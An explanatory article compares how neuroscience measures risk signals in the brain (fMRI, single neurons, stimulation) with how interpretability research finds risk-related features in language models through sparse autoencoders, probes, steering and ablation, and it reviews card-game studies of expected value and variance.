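# Risk features in language models compared with risk circuitry in the brain

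## How brain activity and language-model activations are measured

Neuroeconomics is the study of how brains value options and choose between them. Much of it concerns choice under risk, such as the choice between a sure 20 cents and a coin toss for 40 cents or nothing. Researchers look for brain activity that varies with quantities such as the expected value and variance of the options. Expected value is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the expected value, and neuroeconomists usually use it to measure risk. The sure payment and the coin toss both have an expected value of 20 cents, but the variance is zero for the payment and 400 squared cents for the toss.

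Large language models are neural networks that write text by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Since 2025, researchers have also searched inside these networks for signals related to risk, and some have described their findings in terms from neuroscience. An experiment in which language models gambled prompted much of the discussion. How far the models can be compared with brains depends partly on the tools used to measure each.

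### Brain scans

Most of the evidence about how the human brain processes risk comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active neurons use more oxygen, and the body usually responds by sending more fresh blood than they need, so the blood around them becomes richer in oxygen. The scanner detects this change a few seconds after the neurons fire. It records from small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing thousands of neurons.

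Three brain regions come up repeatedly. The ventral striatum lies deep in the brain, includes the nucleus accumbens, and becomes active when people anticipate a reward. The anterior insula, the front of a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, is often active under risk but also in many other tasks. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is low in the middle of the frontal lobe, and its activity follows the subjective value of options. *Toward an Affective Neuroscience Account of Financial Risk Taking* (Wu, Sacchet and Knutson, 2012) pooled fMRI experiments on gambles and found that higher expected value was most likely to raise activity in the ventral striatum, and higher variance in the anterior insula.

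Blood oxygen is an indirect and sometimes misleading measure of brain activity. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic and while they recalled events from their own lives, and measured oxygen consumption separately. In about 40 percent of the voxels with a significant change in the blood signal, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. This mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, which includes the vmPFC. Averaged over whole areas, a rising signal still went with rising consumption. A falling signal, however, did not reliably mean that consumption had fallen.

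To find activity that follows a quantity such as expected value, a researcher lists that quantity trial by trial, smears the list out in time to match the slow blood response, and fits the recorded signal to it:

Y = βx + ε

Here Y is the signal from a voxel or region, x is the quantity, ε is noise, and β measures how strongly the signal follows x. Estimating β for every voxel gives a map of the brain.

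Many of the variables that a brain region might follow rise and fall together. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, showed how this affects the results when a region follows one variable and the researcher enters another. If both variables are scaled to the same spread, the estimated coefficient is the true β multiplied by the correlation between them, so at a correlation of 0.9 the wrong variable still gets 90% of the true coefficient. This problem arises easily in risk experiments because a bigger prize at the same odds raises both expected value and variance. Researchers can choose gambles in which the two vary independently, or enter both in one regression, which helps only if they are not too closely correlated.

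Wilson and Niv also reanalysed two scanning experiments, one with data from the nucleus accumbens and one with data from the vmPFC. They varied the learning rate, which sets how quickly a simulated learner updates its expectations, from 0.01 to 1, and the brain results barely changed. This robustness helps researchers locate a signal but makes it harder to identify what the signal represents. Wilson and Niv urge extreme caution in using such fits to decide whether an area carries the outcome itself or the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

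Timing causes further errors. In the monetary incentive delay task, a standard test of reward anticipation, a cue announces how much money is at stake, and the participant waits, presses a button when a target flashes, and sees the result. Mumford, Demidenko and colleagues (2025) examined a version of this task in *Unintended bias in the pursuit of collinearity solutions in fMRI analysis*. In that version, a trial takes five to eight seconds and the next follows without a pause, so the blood responses to the steps overlap. Researchers often leave some steps out of the regression, and in the paper's simulations this biased the estimates for the remaining steps. The duration of neural activity also affects the measurements. For events shorter than about two seconds, activity that lasts twice as long produces roughly twice the blood response, so a person who merely takes longer over a risky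 gamble can appear to have stronger activity.

### Single neurons, damage and stimulation

A thin electrode can record the firing of a single neuron without the delay. Because this requires surgery, most of the evidence comes from monkeys. In *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex*, O'Neill and Schultz (2015) recorded neurons next to the vmPFC while macaques looked at cues. Some cues represented gambles with equal expected value but different variance, and others represented safe rewards of different sizes. Of 126 neurons, 16 had firing that varied with risk, 42 with value and only 7 with both.

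fMRI would have blended these cells together. The anterior insula is just as mixed. Yang, Li and Stuphorn (2022), in *Primate anterior insular cortex represents economic decision variables proposed by prospect theory*, recorded 240 neurons there in two macaques and found cells for value, for risk and for the animal's current wealth, with no spatial order among them. Of the 149 neurons that carried any such signal, 50 carried more than one. Single-neuron recording can therefore reveal separate signals inside a region that looks uniform in a scan. It is still correlational, and it samples very few cells.

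To learn whether a behaviour depends on a brain region, researchers have to interfere with the region or study people with an injury there. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, describes the classic standard, the double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A but spares function B, while damage to another area impairs B but spares A. Natural injuries rarely separate functions this cleanly, and they differ in size and shape from patient to patient. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* gives this variety as a reason many researchers moved to imaging, even though imaging cannot establish causes in the same way.

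Electrical stimulation changes a region's activity rather than removing it. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) stimulated the insula in 50 patients who had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures. They counted a reported sensation only if it never followed a sham pulse, came back when they stimulated the same site again, and grew stronger with more current. By that test, stimulating some sites in the middle of the anterior insula produced feelings of anxiety. At the very front, stimulating 81 of 93 sites produced no sensation. Yet this area was the most active part of the insula during a separate task, in which participants had to hold back a mouse click when a rare target appeared. So a region can take part in a task even if stimulating it has no effect that the patient notices.

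### Inside a language model

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it on:

rₗ₊₁ = rₗ + Blockₗ(rₗ)

The running vector r is called the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel that the model's components read from and write to. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

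The individual numbers in this vector seldom have an obvious meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network learns more concepts than it has neurons and stores them in overlapping patterns (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*). Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed vectors along which they can measure or shift the state.

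A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a large set of such directions. Its encoder turns the residual stream into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero:

z = ReLU(Wₑr + bₑ)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions:

r̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is one direction, or feature, and the matching entry of z is how active that feature is at the moment. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the following loss as small as possible:

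Loss = ‖r − r̂‖² + c‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sum of the activities in z, weighted by the constant c. With a large c, the SAE represents each state using few features but reconstructs it somewhat less accurately.

This procedure does not name the features. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used SAEs with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They took the labels from a public database in which OpenAI's GPT models had summarised what the tokens that most strongly activate each feature have in common. A label such as "financial risk" is therefore a guess from examples, and critics dispute how far such guesses can be trusted.

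### Reading and changing activations

A probe starts from a variable that the researcher has already chosen. Given many prompts that describe gambles, and the known variance of each gamble, the researcher fits a linear regression from the activations to the variance:

ŷ = w·r + b

If the predictions ŷ are accurate on gambles not used in the fitting, the variance can be read from the residual stream. For a yes-or-no variable, the researcher uses logistic regression in the same way.

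Steering changes the state while the model runs. The researcher adds a direction d, taken from a probe, from an SAE's decoder or from some other source, at a chosen strength s:

r ← r + s·d

Chen and colleagues asked Gemma to divide 100 dollars between bonds and an American stock index while steering it with the "financial risk" feature at different strengths. Stronger steering moved more of the money into bonds, on average over 100 runs at each strength. They interpreted this as an increase in risk aversion, which is a reasonable description of the behaviour. But stocks and bonds differ in expected return as well as in variance, and the word "risk" has its own associations, so the shift does not show what the feature tracks.

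Ablation removes something. If f(x) is the activation of some component on input x, researchers replace it with zero or with its average over a dataset D:

f(x) ← 0, or f(x) ← mean of f over D

Researchers can also remove the component of the model's state r along a single direction d of length 1, leaving the rest of the state unchanged, with r ← r − (r·d)d. If the model's choices change, they depended in some way on that component.

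Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. With x as the current input and x̃ as a different one, the operation is:

f(x) ← f(x̃)

Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate activation patching on a network that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of rain, but replaced the activation of an early component with one saved from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. A version for risk would use two prompts that differ only in the variance of a gamble, and test which activations change the model's choice when swapped between them.

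### The two sets of methods side by side

Chen and colleagues, writing for economists, explained SAE labels by comparing them to brain scans. Neuroscientists note which brain regions become active when a person sees a face or hears music, and interpretability researchers note which features are active on certain words. In both cases, researchers infer the meaning from the pattern of responses. The analogy is convenient, but Chen and colleagues add that brain regions often specialise, while a language model has no built-in reason to keep its functions apart.

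Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that neuroscientists spent decades working out what they can justifiably conclude from each kind of measurement, and that people who study models now face the same questions.

| In brains | In language models | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Regression map from fMRI | Probe | Activity and variable go together |
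| Recording from one neuron | Reading one SAE feature | The same, for a single unit |
| Lesion or temporary silencing | Ablation | Behaviour depends on the part |
| Electrical stimulation | Steering | Pushing the activity changes behaviour |
| No close counterpart | Activation patching | The part carries what differs between two inputs |

A regression map differs from a probe because it predicts brain activity from the variable, whereas a probe predicts the variable from the activity. Probing is closer to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which researchers decode a variable from many voxels at once. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) treats these two methods as essentially equivalent. With either method, researchers can decode information that the system does not use. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts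 of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

Lesions and ablations can reveal more about what a part does, but both also disturb the rest of the system. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song area stops the singing at once. The birds recover after permanent damage to the same area, which suggests that the sudden silencing had also disrupted downstream circuits. In language models, later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), and the amount varies by input. A small ablation effect may therefore understate what the part normally does, and a large one may include disruption elsewhere.

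Steering experiments can use a random vector of the same length as the steering vector as a control, like the sham pulse in the stimulation study. A real effect should also grow with steering strength, as it did in the experiment with stocks and bonds.

Brain and model measurements differ most in access. Someone who has a model's weights can record every activation at every layer, then rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and change one thing. Brain experiments allow much less access and control. The 50 patients who received stimulation had a total of 478 electrodes in the insula, in positions that suited their surgery. A person who has just seen the outcome of one gamble is also not in quite the same state for the next, so neuroscientists have to average over many similar trials instead of repeating one exactly. Outside researchers don't have this access to models that companies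 keep private. Chen and colleagues chose Gemma partly because it is open, although it is small by current standards.

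## What "risk" means, and what a risk signal could be tracking

A researcher looking for a risk signal in a brain scan or a model's activations needs a numerical measure of risk to compare it with. Several measures are possible because "risk" has several meanings. O'Neill and Schultz contrast the dictionary sense (the possibility of loss, injury or something else unwelcome) with the sense common in economics (how widely the possible outcomes spread). In the economic sense, a gamble can be risky even if every outcome is a gain.

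### Four options worth $20 on average

Suppose someone can choose one of four options:

- A: $20 for certain
- B: a 50% chance of $40 and a 50% chance of nothing
- C: a 50% chance of winning $60 and a 50% chance of losing $20
- D: a 90% chance of winning $30 and a 10% chance of losing $70

If each outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ, the expected value and the variance are:

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Var = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − EV)²

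For D, the expected value is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 70 = 20, and the variance is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900. Wu and colleagues credit the idea of expected value to Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat, and the use of variance as a measure of financial risk to Harry Markowitz.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Variance (squared dollars) | 0 | 400 | 1,600 | 900 |
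| Probability of loss | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Worst loss | none | none | $20 | $70 |
| Skewness | undefined | 0 | 0 | −2.7 |

C has the highest variance and the highest probability of loss, but D has the largest possible loss. A signal that is stronger for C than for D could follow variance or the probability of loss, and a signal that is stronger for D could follow the size of the largest possible loss. Comparing A with B helps to separate variance from the probability of loss, since B has more variance than A but no chance of a loss. A report of a "risk signal" has to specify which of these quantities the signal follows.

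Skewness measures how lopsided the outcomes are:

Skew = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − EV)³ / Var^(3/2)

D has negative skewness because its rare outcome is bad. Its mirror image, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $110, has the same expected value and variance, but its skewness is +2.7 and the player cannot lose money. Most people would not call these two gambles equally risky. In *Deconstructing risk*, Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2011) had 23 people choose between sure amounts and lotteries whose variance and skewness varied independently. A model with separate terms for variance and skewness fitted the choices better than a model with variance alone. Some participants had strong preferences about skewness but were insensitive to variance.

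Variance also differs from the probability of winning. With the two prizes fixed, variance is highest at even odds. If the chance of $40 in option B rises from 50% to 90%, the variance falls from 400 to 144. It also falls to 144 if the chance drops to 10%, although that gamble is much worse.

All these calculations require known probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from what O'Neill and Schultz call ambiguity, where they are not. Suppose a bag holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and a person wins $60 for drawing red and loses $20 for drawing blue. The outcomes are the same as in C, but the expected value could be anywhere from −$20 to $60, and a researcher cannot calculate the variance without assuming something about the bag. A person who refuses this offer but accepts C may dislike not knowing the odds.

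Danger in the everyday sense may involve no payoffs or probabilities. For example, a sentence about a species at risk of extinction describes a possible harm but has no variance for a signal to track.

### Risk attitude

Variance and the other quantities in the table describe an option. Risk attitude describes whoever is choosing. The simplest way to write it down is the mean-variance rule:

value = EV − b × Var

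b is positive for someone who avoids variance, zero for someone indifferent to it and negative for someone who seeks it. With b = 0.01, A is worth $20, B $16, C $4 and D $11. Each value is also a certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the person would find just as good as the gamble. With b = −0.01, C becomes the best option, at $36, although its variance is still 1,600.

To measure risk attitude in language models, *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) includes 10,000 choices between a riskier and a safer lottery with the same expected value but different variance. This prevents a model from choosing the riskier lottery just because it pays more on average. But a model that chooses the safer lottery may be avoiding either the extra variance or, if the riskier lottery includes a possible loss, that loss.

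Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, handles losses explicitly. It values each outcome x as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, here zero:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

An α below 1 means each extra dollar counts for less than the one before, and a λ above 1 means a loss weighs more than an equal gain. With the usual settings of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, and each outcome weighted by its probability, the values are 14.0 for A, 12.8 for B, 2.6 for C and 8.5 for D. The mean-variance rule with b = 0.01 gives the same order.

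The full theory also distorts the probabilities, giving small chances more weight than their actual probability. With the standard settings, the 10% chance of losing $70 counts as about 17%, and the value of D falls to −1.9, below C at 1.2. Which of the four options is worst therefore depends on which version of the theory is used.

O'Neill and Schultz point out that an agent following prospect theory needs no signal for variance, because its caution comes from the shape of v, which it can apply to one outcome at a time. An agent following the mean-variance rule does need such a signal. Choices may not reveal which rule an agent follows. Symmonds and colleagues note that preferences over expected value, variance, skewness and further such terms can approximate any utility curve, the older and simpler relative of v. A language model that avoids gamble C therefore need not contain a variance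 signal, and finding out whether it does requires examining the model's internals.

### What people call risky

Language models learn from human writing, so it matters what people mean by "risk". Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *What drives risk perception?*, showed nine charts of possible investment returns to 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 other people in nine countries. The charts all had an average return of 6% but differed in spread and shape. Participants rated how risky each investment seemed, from 1 to 7.

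Doubling the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, had no detectable effect on the ratings, even among professionals. The best predictor was the probability of loss, which accounted for 85% of the variation in the professionals' average ratings and 79% in everyone else's. Positively skewed investments seemed riskier than negatively skewed ones, probably because they lost money more often, although their worst losses were smaller. Judged this way, C would seem riskier than D.

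Participants did say they would be less likely to invest when the standard deviation was larger. They also had to judge everything from charts, where a difference in spread may be harder to notice than in numbers. Even so, "risky" was a poor guide to variance in a profession that uses variance as its standard measure of risk.

Outside finance, "risk" has an even broader meaning. *On the semantic representation of risk* asked people which words they associated with risk and found five groups, which it named Threat, Fortune, Activity, Investment and Analysis. Threat was the most prominent, but the other four together made up more than half of the associations.

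Researchers who define risk by example can combine the chance of harm with its severity. *Representation Engineering* (2023) looked for separate directions for probability, risk and monetary value, using pairs of described events in which one event was more probable, riskier or more costly than the other. This treats risk separately from probability and monetary value, but one event could still seem riskier than another because the harm is more likely, more severe or both.

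### Features with "risk" in the label

Neuronpedia is a public website where researchers can browse the features of many sparse autoencoders. Language models wrote the labels below from examples, as they did the labels that Chen and colleagues used. Most of the labels below were produced by a method that Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page attributes to OpenAI. According to the site, automatic labelling often fails to describe a feature accurately.

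Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that a feature promotes. These are the tokens whose next-token scores rise most when the feature's direction passes directly to the output step. The features in the table come from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model with 32 layers.

| Model and layer | Automatic label | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | references to risk management | Risk, Trend, Lieberman |
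| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | words related to risk or risky actions | risky, gamble, bets |
| GPT-2 small, layer 5 | words related to various types of risks or mentions of risk-taking | taking, gamble, aversion |
| GPT-2 small | words related to the concept of risk or endangerment | losing, extinction, endanger |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | concepts related to gambling and risk-taking behavior | playing, winning, slot |
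| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 | themes of courage and resilience in writing | bold, courage, risk |

The GPT-2 features mostly seem to track vocabulary. The one in layer 5 is active on about 3 tokens in 10,000, and "taking" and "aversion" are words that often follow "risk". The endangerment feature fits the everyday sense of danger. The Llama gambling feature also promotes "RTP" ("return to player", the share of bets a slot machine pays back), which suggests it is active on text about casinos.

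The courage feature is the easiest to mistake for a risk attitude. It promotes the words "daring" and "brave" as well as "risk", but a story about a reckless climber could activate it even if the model always picks a sure $20 over a gamble.

Promoted tokens are less informative for features in early layers, because most of those features' influence passes through later layers. Llama's layer-3 feature for "the concept of risk and risk-taking behavior" mainly promotes fragments with no obvious connection to risk. In the version of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions, a layer-7 feature that Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled "risk" very weakly promotes "albums" and "Consult".

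### Gamble C without the word "risk"

Suppose a model reads, "You have a 50% chance of winning $60 and a 50% chance of losing $20." This is gamble C, which has the highest variance of the four options. But the sentence contains no form of the word "risk", nor the words "danger", "bet" or "gamble".

The GPT-2 features for risk words would probably stay inactive. The Llama features for the concept of risk and for courage probably would too, if their labels are right. It is less clear whether the endangerment feature would be active. It promotes "losing", so it is probably active just before that word in phrases such as "at risk of losing", and "losing" alone may not activate it. The gambling feature might be active, because talk of chances and winnings resembles casino text, but then it should also be active on gamble B.

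Other features are better candidates. GPT-2 small has one for numbers and percentages before the word "chance" and another for percentages, likelihoods and probabilities. Both would probably be active on gamble C, and about as active on gamble B, which has the same odds and a quarter of the variance. Activity on a single gamble is therefore weak evidence that a feature tracks variance. A better test is whether its activity rises with the variance, from A to B to D to C. Another test is a sentence such as "There is no risk: you will receive $20", where a feature for the word "risk" should be active and a variance signal should be close to zero. These predictions are based on the features' labels and promoted tokens, and running the models would be a quick way to check them.

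Tests on a different concept, reasoning, suggest that many such features would fail. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. A language model then wrote non-reasoning texts that activated the remaining features, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not, so no feature passed every test.

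Ma and colleagues also argue mathematically that the penalty on activity in a sparse autoencoder favors cues that are always the same, such as the word "wait" in reasoning, over content that varies in many ways. Varied content is spread over many small activities, which the penalty pushes to zero. In their simplified model, the part of this content that survives shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The word "risk" is a constant cue, while gambles vary in many ways. The argument therefore gives researchers a reason to expect to find a feature for the word first, but it does not rule out a variance feature, because variance is a single number that a model could in principle store along one direction.

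A reward model offers another case. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot learns to give answers people prefer. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a weighted sum of feature activities:

score = Σ zᵢwᵢ

Feature 34669, which GPT-4o labelled "Risk-taking and consequences", has a weight of −0.000885. One text that activates it calls stealing a risk and advises the reader to be prepared to take it, and another lists the penalties for identity theft. Another feature, "Harmful actions and advice", has almost the same weight, −0.000877. These examples suggest that the reward model penalises answers that encourage crime, which is a simpler explanation for the negative weight than risk aversion. Gamble C involves no crime, so feature 34669 would probably be inactive and leave the score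 unchanged.

### Topic, variance and disposition

A feature for the topic of risk is active when a text discusses risk, regardless of what is at stake. A signal for variance changes from option to option and should not depend on the wording. A disposition to take risks is a tendency to choose in a certain way across many offers. In the mean-variance rule, it is the number b, which stays the same whether the model's input describes A or C.

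Even a signal for one specific risk may be present while a model reads but hard to find when it makes a decision. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) planted a specific risk, such as a large settlement payment, in company filings and gave the filings to language models. The models' activations encoded the risk at the passage describing it, even in very long filings. At the point of decision, however, standard probes could not recover what the passage said.

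Variance and disposition are hard to separate by steering because the mean-variance rule multiplies them. With b = 0.01, gamble C is worth $4. If steering doubles the model's internal estimate of the variance, the value drops to −$12. Doubling b instead has the same effect. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to check whether steering changed the variance estimate, for example by measuring it with a probe. The experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved Gemma's money into bonds fits either account. It also fits a third, in which steering made dangers more prominent and the model gave the kind of advice that usually follows talk of danger.

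There is direct evidence that a signal can track the topic of risk without controlling a model's disposition to take risks. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built one steering direction for Gemma 2 9B from words alone, by subtracting its activations on 19 safety words from those on 20 risk words. Adding this direction barely changed the model's choices between gambles. The word lists help explain why, because the risk words mix nearly all the meanings in this section, including "danger", "volatility", "loss", "probability" and "daring", and the safety words include "gain".

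Zhu and colleagues built another direction from behaviour. They had Gemma make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100, estimated how strongly it preferred each gamble, and fitted those preferences to its activations. Adding this direction did make the model more likely to choose gambles such as an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000, and subtracting it made the model less likely to. This effect on choices is better evidence of a disposition than any label is. But the gambles used to build the direction differed in expected value as well as variance, so it may partly reflect a gamble's overall attractiveness to the model.

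## How brains encode expected reward and variance

*Neural Differentiation of Expected Reward and Risk in Human Subcortical Structures* (Preuschoff, Bossaerts and Quartz, 2006) used a card game in which expected value and variance are uncorrelated, to distinguish the brain signals for each.

### The card game

Each round uses ten freshly shuffled cards, numbered 1 to 10. The player first bets $1 on whether the second card will be higher or lower than the first. The first card then appears, followed about seven seconds later by the second. The player wins or loses $1 and reports which, with a 25-cent penalty for a wrong report. Nineteen people each played 90 rounds in a scanner.

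Before the first card, the chance of winning is 50% for either bet. If someone has bet on "lower" and the first card is C, then C − 1 of the remaining nine cards are lower, so the probability of winning is p = (C − 1)/9. The expected value and variance of the gamble are now:

EV = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Var = 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

The second line follows because variance is the average squared outcome minus the square of the expected value, and the squared outcome here is always 1.

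| First card (bet on "lower") | Chance of winning | Expected value | Variance (squared dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | −$1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 22% | −$0.56 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 44% | −$0.11 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 78% | +$0.56 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 100% | +$1.00 | 0 |

Expected value rises linearly with p, while variance peaks at p = 0.5 and falls symmetrically on either side. First cards of 3 and 8 have the same variance but opposite expected values. The other cards pair up in the same way, so the correlation between expected value and variance across all ten cards is zero. The correlation is zero only because p covers the whole range, since expected value and variance rise together between 0 and 0.5.

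The player bets before learning anything, so no strategy is better than any other, and there is nothing to decide while waiting for the second card. Brain activity during the wait is therefore unlikely to come from planning a choice. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show that people use these signals to choose. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* (Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2008), a review by several of the researchers involved, calls the conditions "purely perceptual".

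### Which regions followed the line and the arch

The analysis split the seven-second wait into the first second and the remaining six. Activity linked to the first second tracked expected value in the ventral striatum, the putamen (another part of the striatum), the midbrain and a few other areas. In the ventral striatum and putamen, a straight line accounted for 66% to 87% of the variation among the average responses to the ten probabilities.

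Activity linked to the later period followed variance in the ventral striatum, midbrain, thalamus and anterior insula on both sides. In the first three regions, an arch-shaped curve accounted for 80% to 89% of the variation among the averages. In one part of the left ventral striatum, activity followed expected value early in the wait and variance later.

These percentages overstate the fit, because the researchers had selected the regions for following the curves in the same data. Two further checks are more convincing. An on-off signal, low when the result was certain and high otherwise, fitted significantly worse than the arch. Between the bet and the first card, when the chance of winning was always 50%, activity in the same regions was about as high as at the top of the arch.

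The timing is less certain because the scanner took one image every two seconds and the wait was always about the same length. A signal that appears late in the wait could be a slow reaction to the first card or preparation for the second. Preuschoff, Quartz and Bossaerts acknowledge this problem for the insula in *Human Insula Activation Reflects Risk Prediction Errors As Well As Risk* (2008) and note that varying the wait would resolve it.

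The arch fits not only variance but also standard deviation and entropy (the average information the outcome will supply), which peak at p = 0.5 too. The three measures differ mainly near p = 0 and p = 1. At p = 1/9, variance is 40% of its peak, entropy 50% and standard deviation 63%. Changing the stakes separates them better, because doubling the stakes quadruples variance, doubles standard deviation and leaves entropy unchanged. The card game had only one stake, so it could not separate variance from entropy this way, or expected value from the probability of winning.

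*Reward value coding distinct from risk attitude-related uncertainty coding* (Tobler, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2007) used pictures that each stood for a particular amount and probability of reward. As Schultz and colleagues report, activity in part of the striatum rose with both amount and probability, as a signal for expected value should. Activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead and above the eyes, followed variance but not expected value. This variance signal peaked about four seconds after the picture, compared with about six seconds for the one in the striatum.

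The orbitofrontal signal was also stronger in people who preferred safe options in a separate test, while a signal nearer the midline was stronger in those who preferred risky ones. These signals therefore depend on the person as well as the gamble. The correlations with risk attitude were high, at 0.74 and 0.85, but they are probably overestimates because the test of attitude consisted of four choices and the researchers picked the regions that showed the correlation.

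Brain activity also depends on whether people know the odds. Schultz and colleagues describe an experiment on ambiguity in which people chose between a sure amount and a gamble with either known or partly unknown probabilities. The orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, were more active when the odds were unclear. The caudate nucleus, in the upper striatum, was more active when they were known. Schultz and colleagues call the caudate activity a risk signal, but it also rose with the expected value of the options people chose. Since many people dislike ambiguous gambles, the caudate may instead have been responding to options they found more attractive.

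### Errors in predicting risk

A person can misjudge how much an outcome will vary as well as how good it will be on average. Preuschoff and colleagues defined the risk prediction error as the difference between the squared reward prediction error and its expected size. If R is the reward received, then at the second card:

risk prediction error = (R − EV)² − Var

Suppose a player bets on "lower", sees a 3 and then a 2, and wins. The expected value was −0.56, so the reward prediction error is 1 + 0.56 = 1.56, and its square is 2.42. The variance was 0.69, so the risk prediction error is +1.73. If the player had lost, as was more likely, it would have been −0.49. Someone who did not know the odds could use these errors to learn how risky a gamble is:

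new variance estimate = old estimate + α × risk prediction error

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The players in the card game knew the deck and did not need to learn, so the experiment could test for the error signal but could not show that anyone learned from it.

The first card also produces a risk prediction error. It moves the expected value from zero to 2p − 1, and the average squared size of this move is 0.41. A first card of 10 moves the expected value to 1, so the error is 1 − 0.41 = +0.59. A first card of 5 barely moves it, so the error is −0.40.

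Preuschoff and colleagues found early activity in the anterior insula that followed the risk prediction error, and later activity, slightly higher and further forward, that followed variance. The early signal in the right insula rose roughly linearly with the size of the error, which accounted for 65% of the variation among the average responses.

After the first card, however, the risk prediction error rises by the same amount as the variance falls. The squared move is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − Var, so the risk prediction error is 0.59 − Var. Only timing can separate a signal for one from a reversed signal for the other, and the timing is the weakest part of the data. When Preuschoff and colleagues fitted a single arch to the whole wait, as earlier studies had done, the effect in the insula became much weaker. One would expect this if an early signal and a later, opposite one partly cancelled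 out.

The second card gives a better test because the error depends on both the odds and whether the player wins. Activity after this card also followed the error, in regions that the researchers had chosen using only responses to the first card. But in this game the error is positive exactly when the less likely result occurs, so a response to surprise would produce much the same activity.

*Risk and risk prediction error signals in anterior insula* (2010) pointed out that researchers had compared insula activity only with objective risk, calculated from the odds, although an optimist and a pessimist may judge the same gamble differently. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (Kim, Hellrung and colleagues, 2025) tested this distinction with 41 people. Each cue indicated whether a drop of liquid was certain, possible or ruled out, and the liquid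 could be pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. Participants rated many of the cues and then what they received. The anterior insula mainly tracked risk prediction errors calculated from these ratings, while the middle insula mainly tracked those calculated from the odds. The anterior signal appeared at both the cue and the outcome, and at the cue it was stronger for unpleasant liquids.

Kim and colleagues used "risk prediction error" for a different quantity, the absolute difference between the outcome and what the person expected, with no variance subtracted. If a cue gives a 50% chance of a pleasant liquid worth 1, the outcome is 0.5 away from the expected value either way, so their error is 0.5. By the 2008 formula, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so the risk prediction error is zero, as it is for cues with a certain outcome. The 2025 results therefore support a signal in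 the insula for how far outcomes differ from expectations in either direction, but they do not test whether the brain compares that difference with the expected variance.

### Dopamine neurons

Schultz and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 2003, in which two macaques saw pictures that signalled a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of a drop of juice two seconds later. The researchers recorded dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that send signals to the striatum and other reward areas.

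Most of the neurons fired a short burst when the picture appeared, and the burst was larger when juice was more likely. In some, firing also rose more slowly until the juice was due. This rise was largest at 50%, smaller at 25% and 75%, and absent when the outcome was certain. The size of a neuron's burst did not predict the size of its slow rise. So the same population of neurons seemed to signal expected value first and uncertainty afterwards, much as the human striatum did in the card game.

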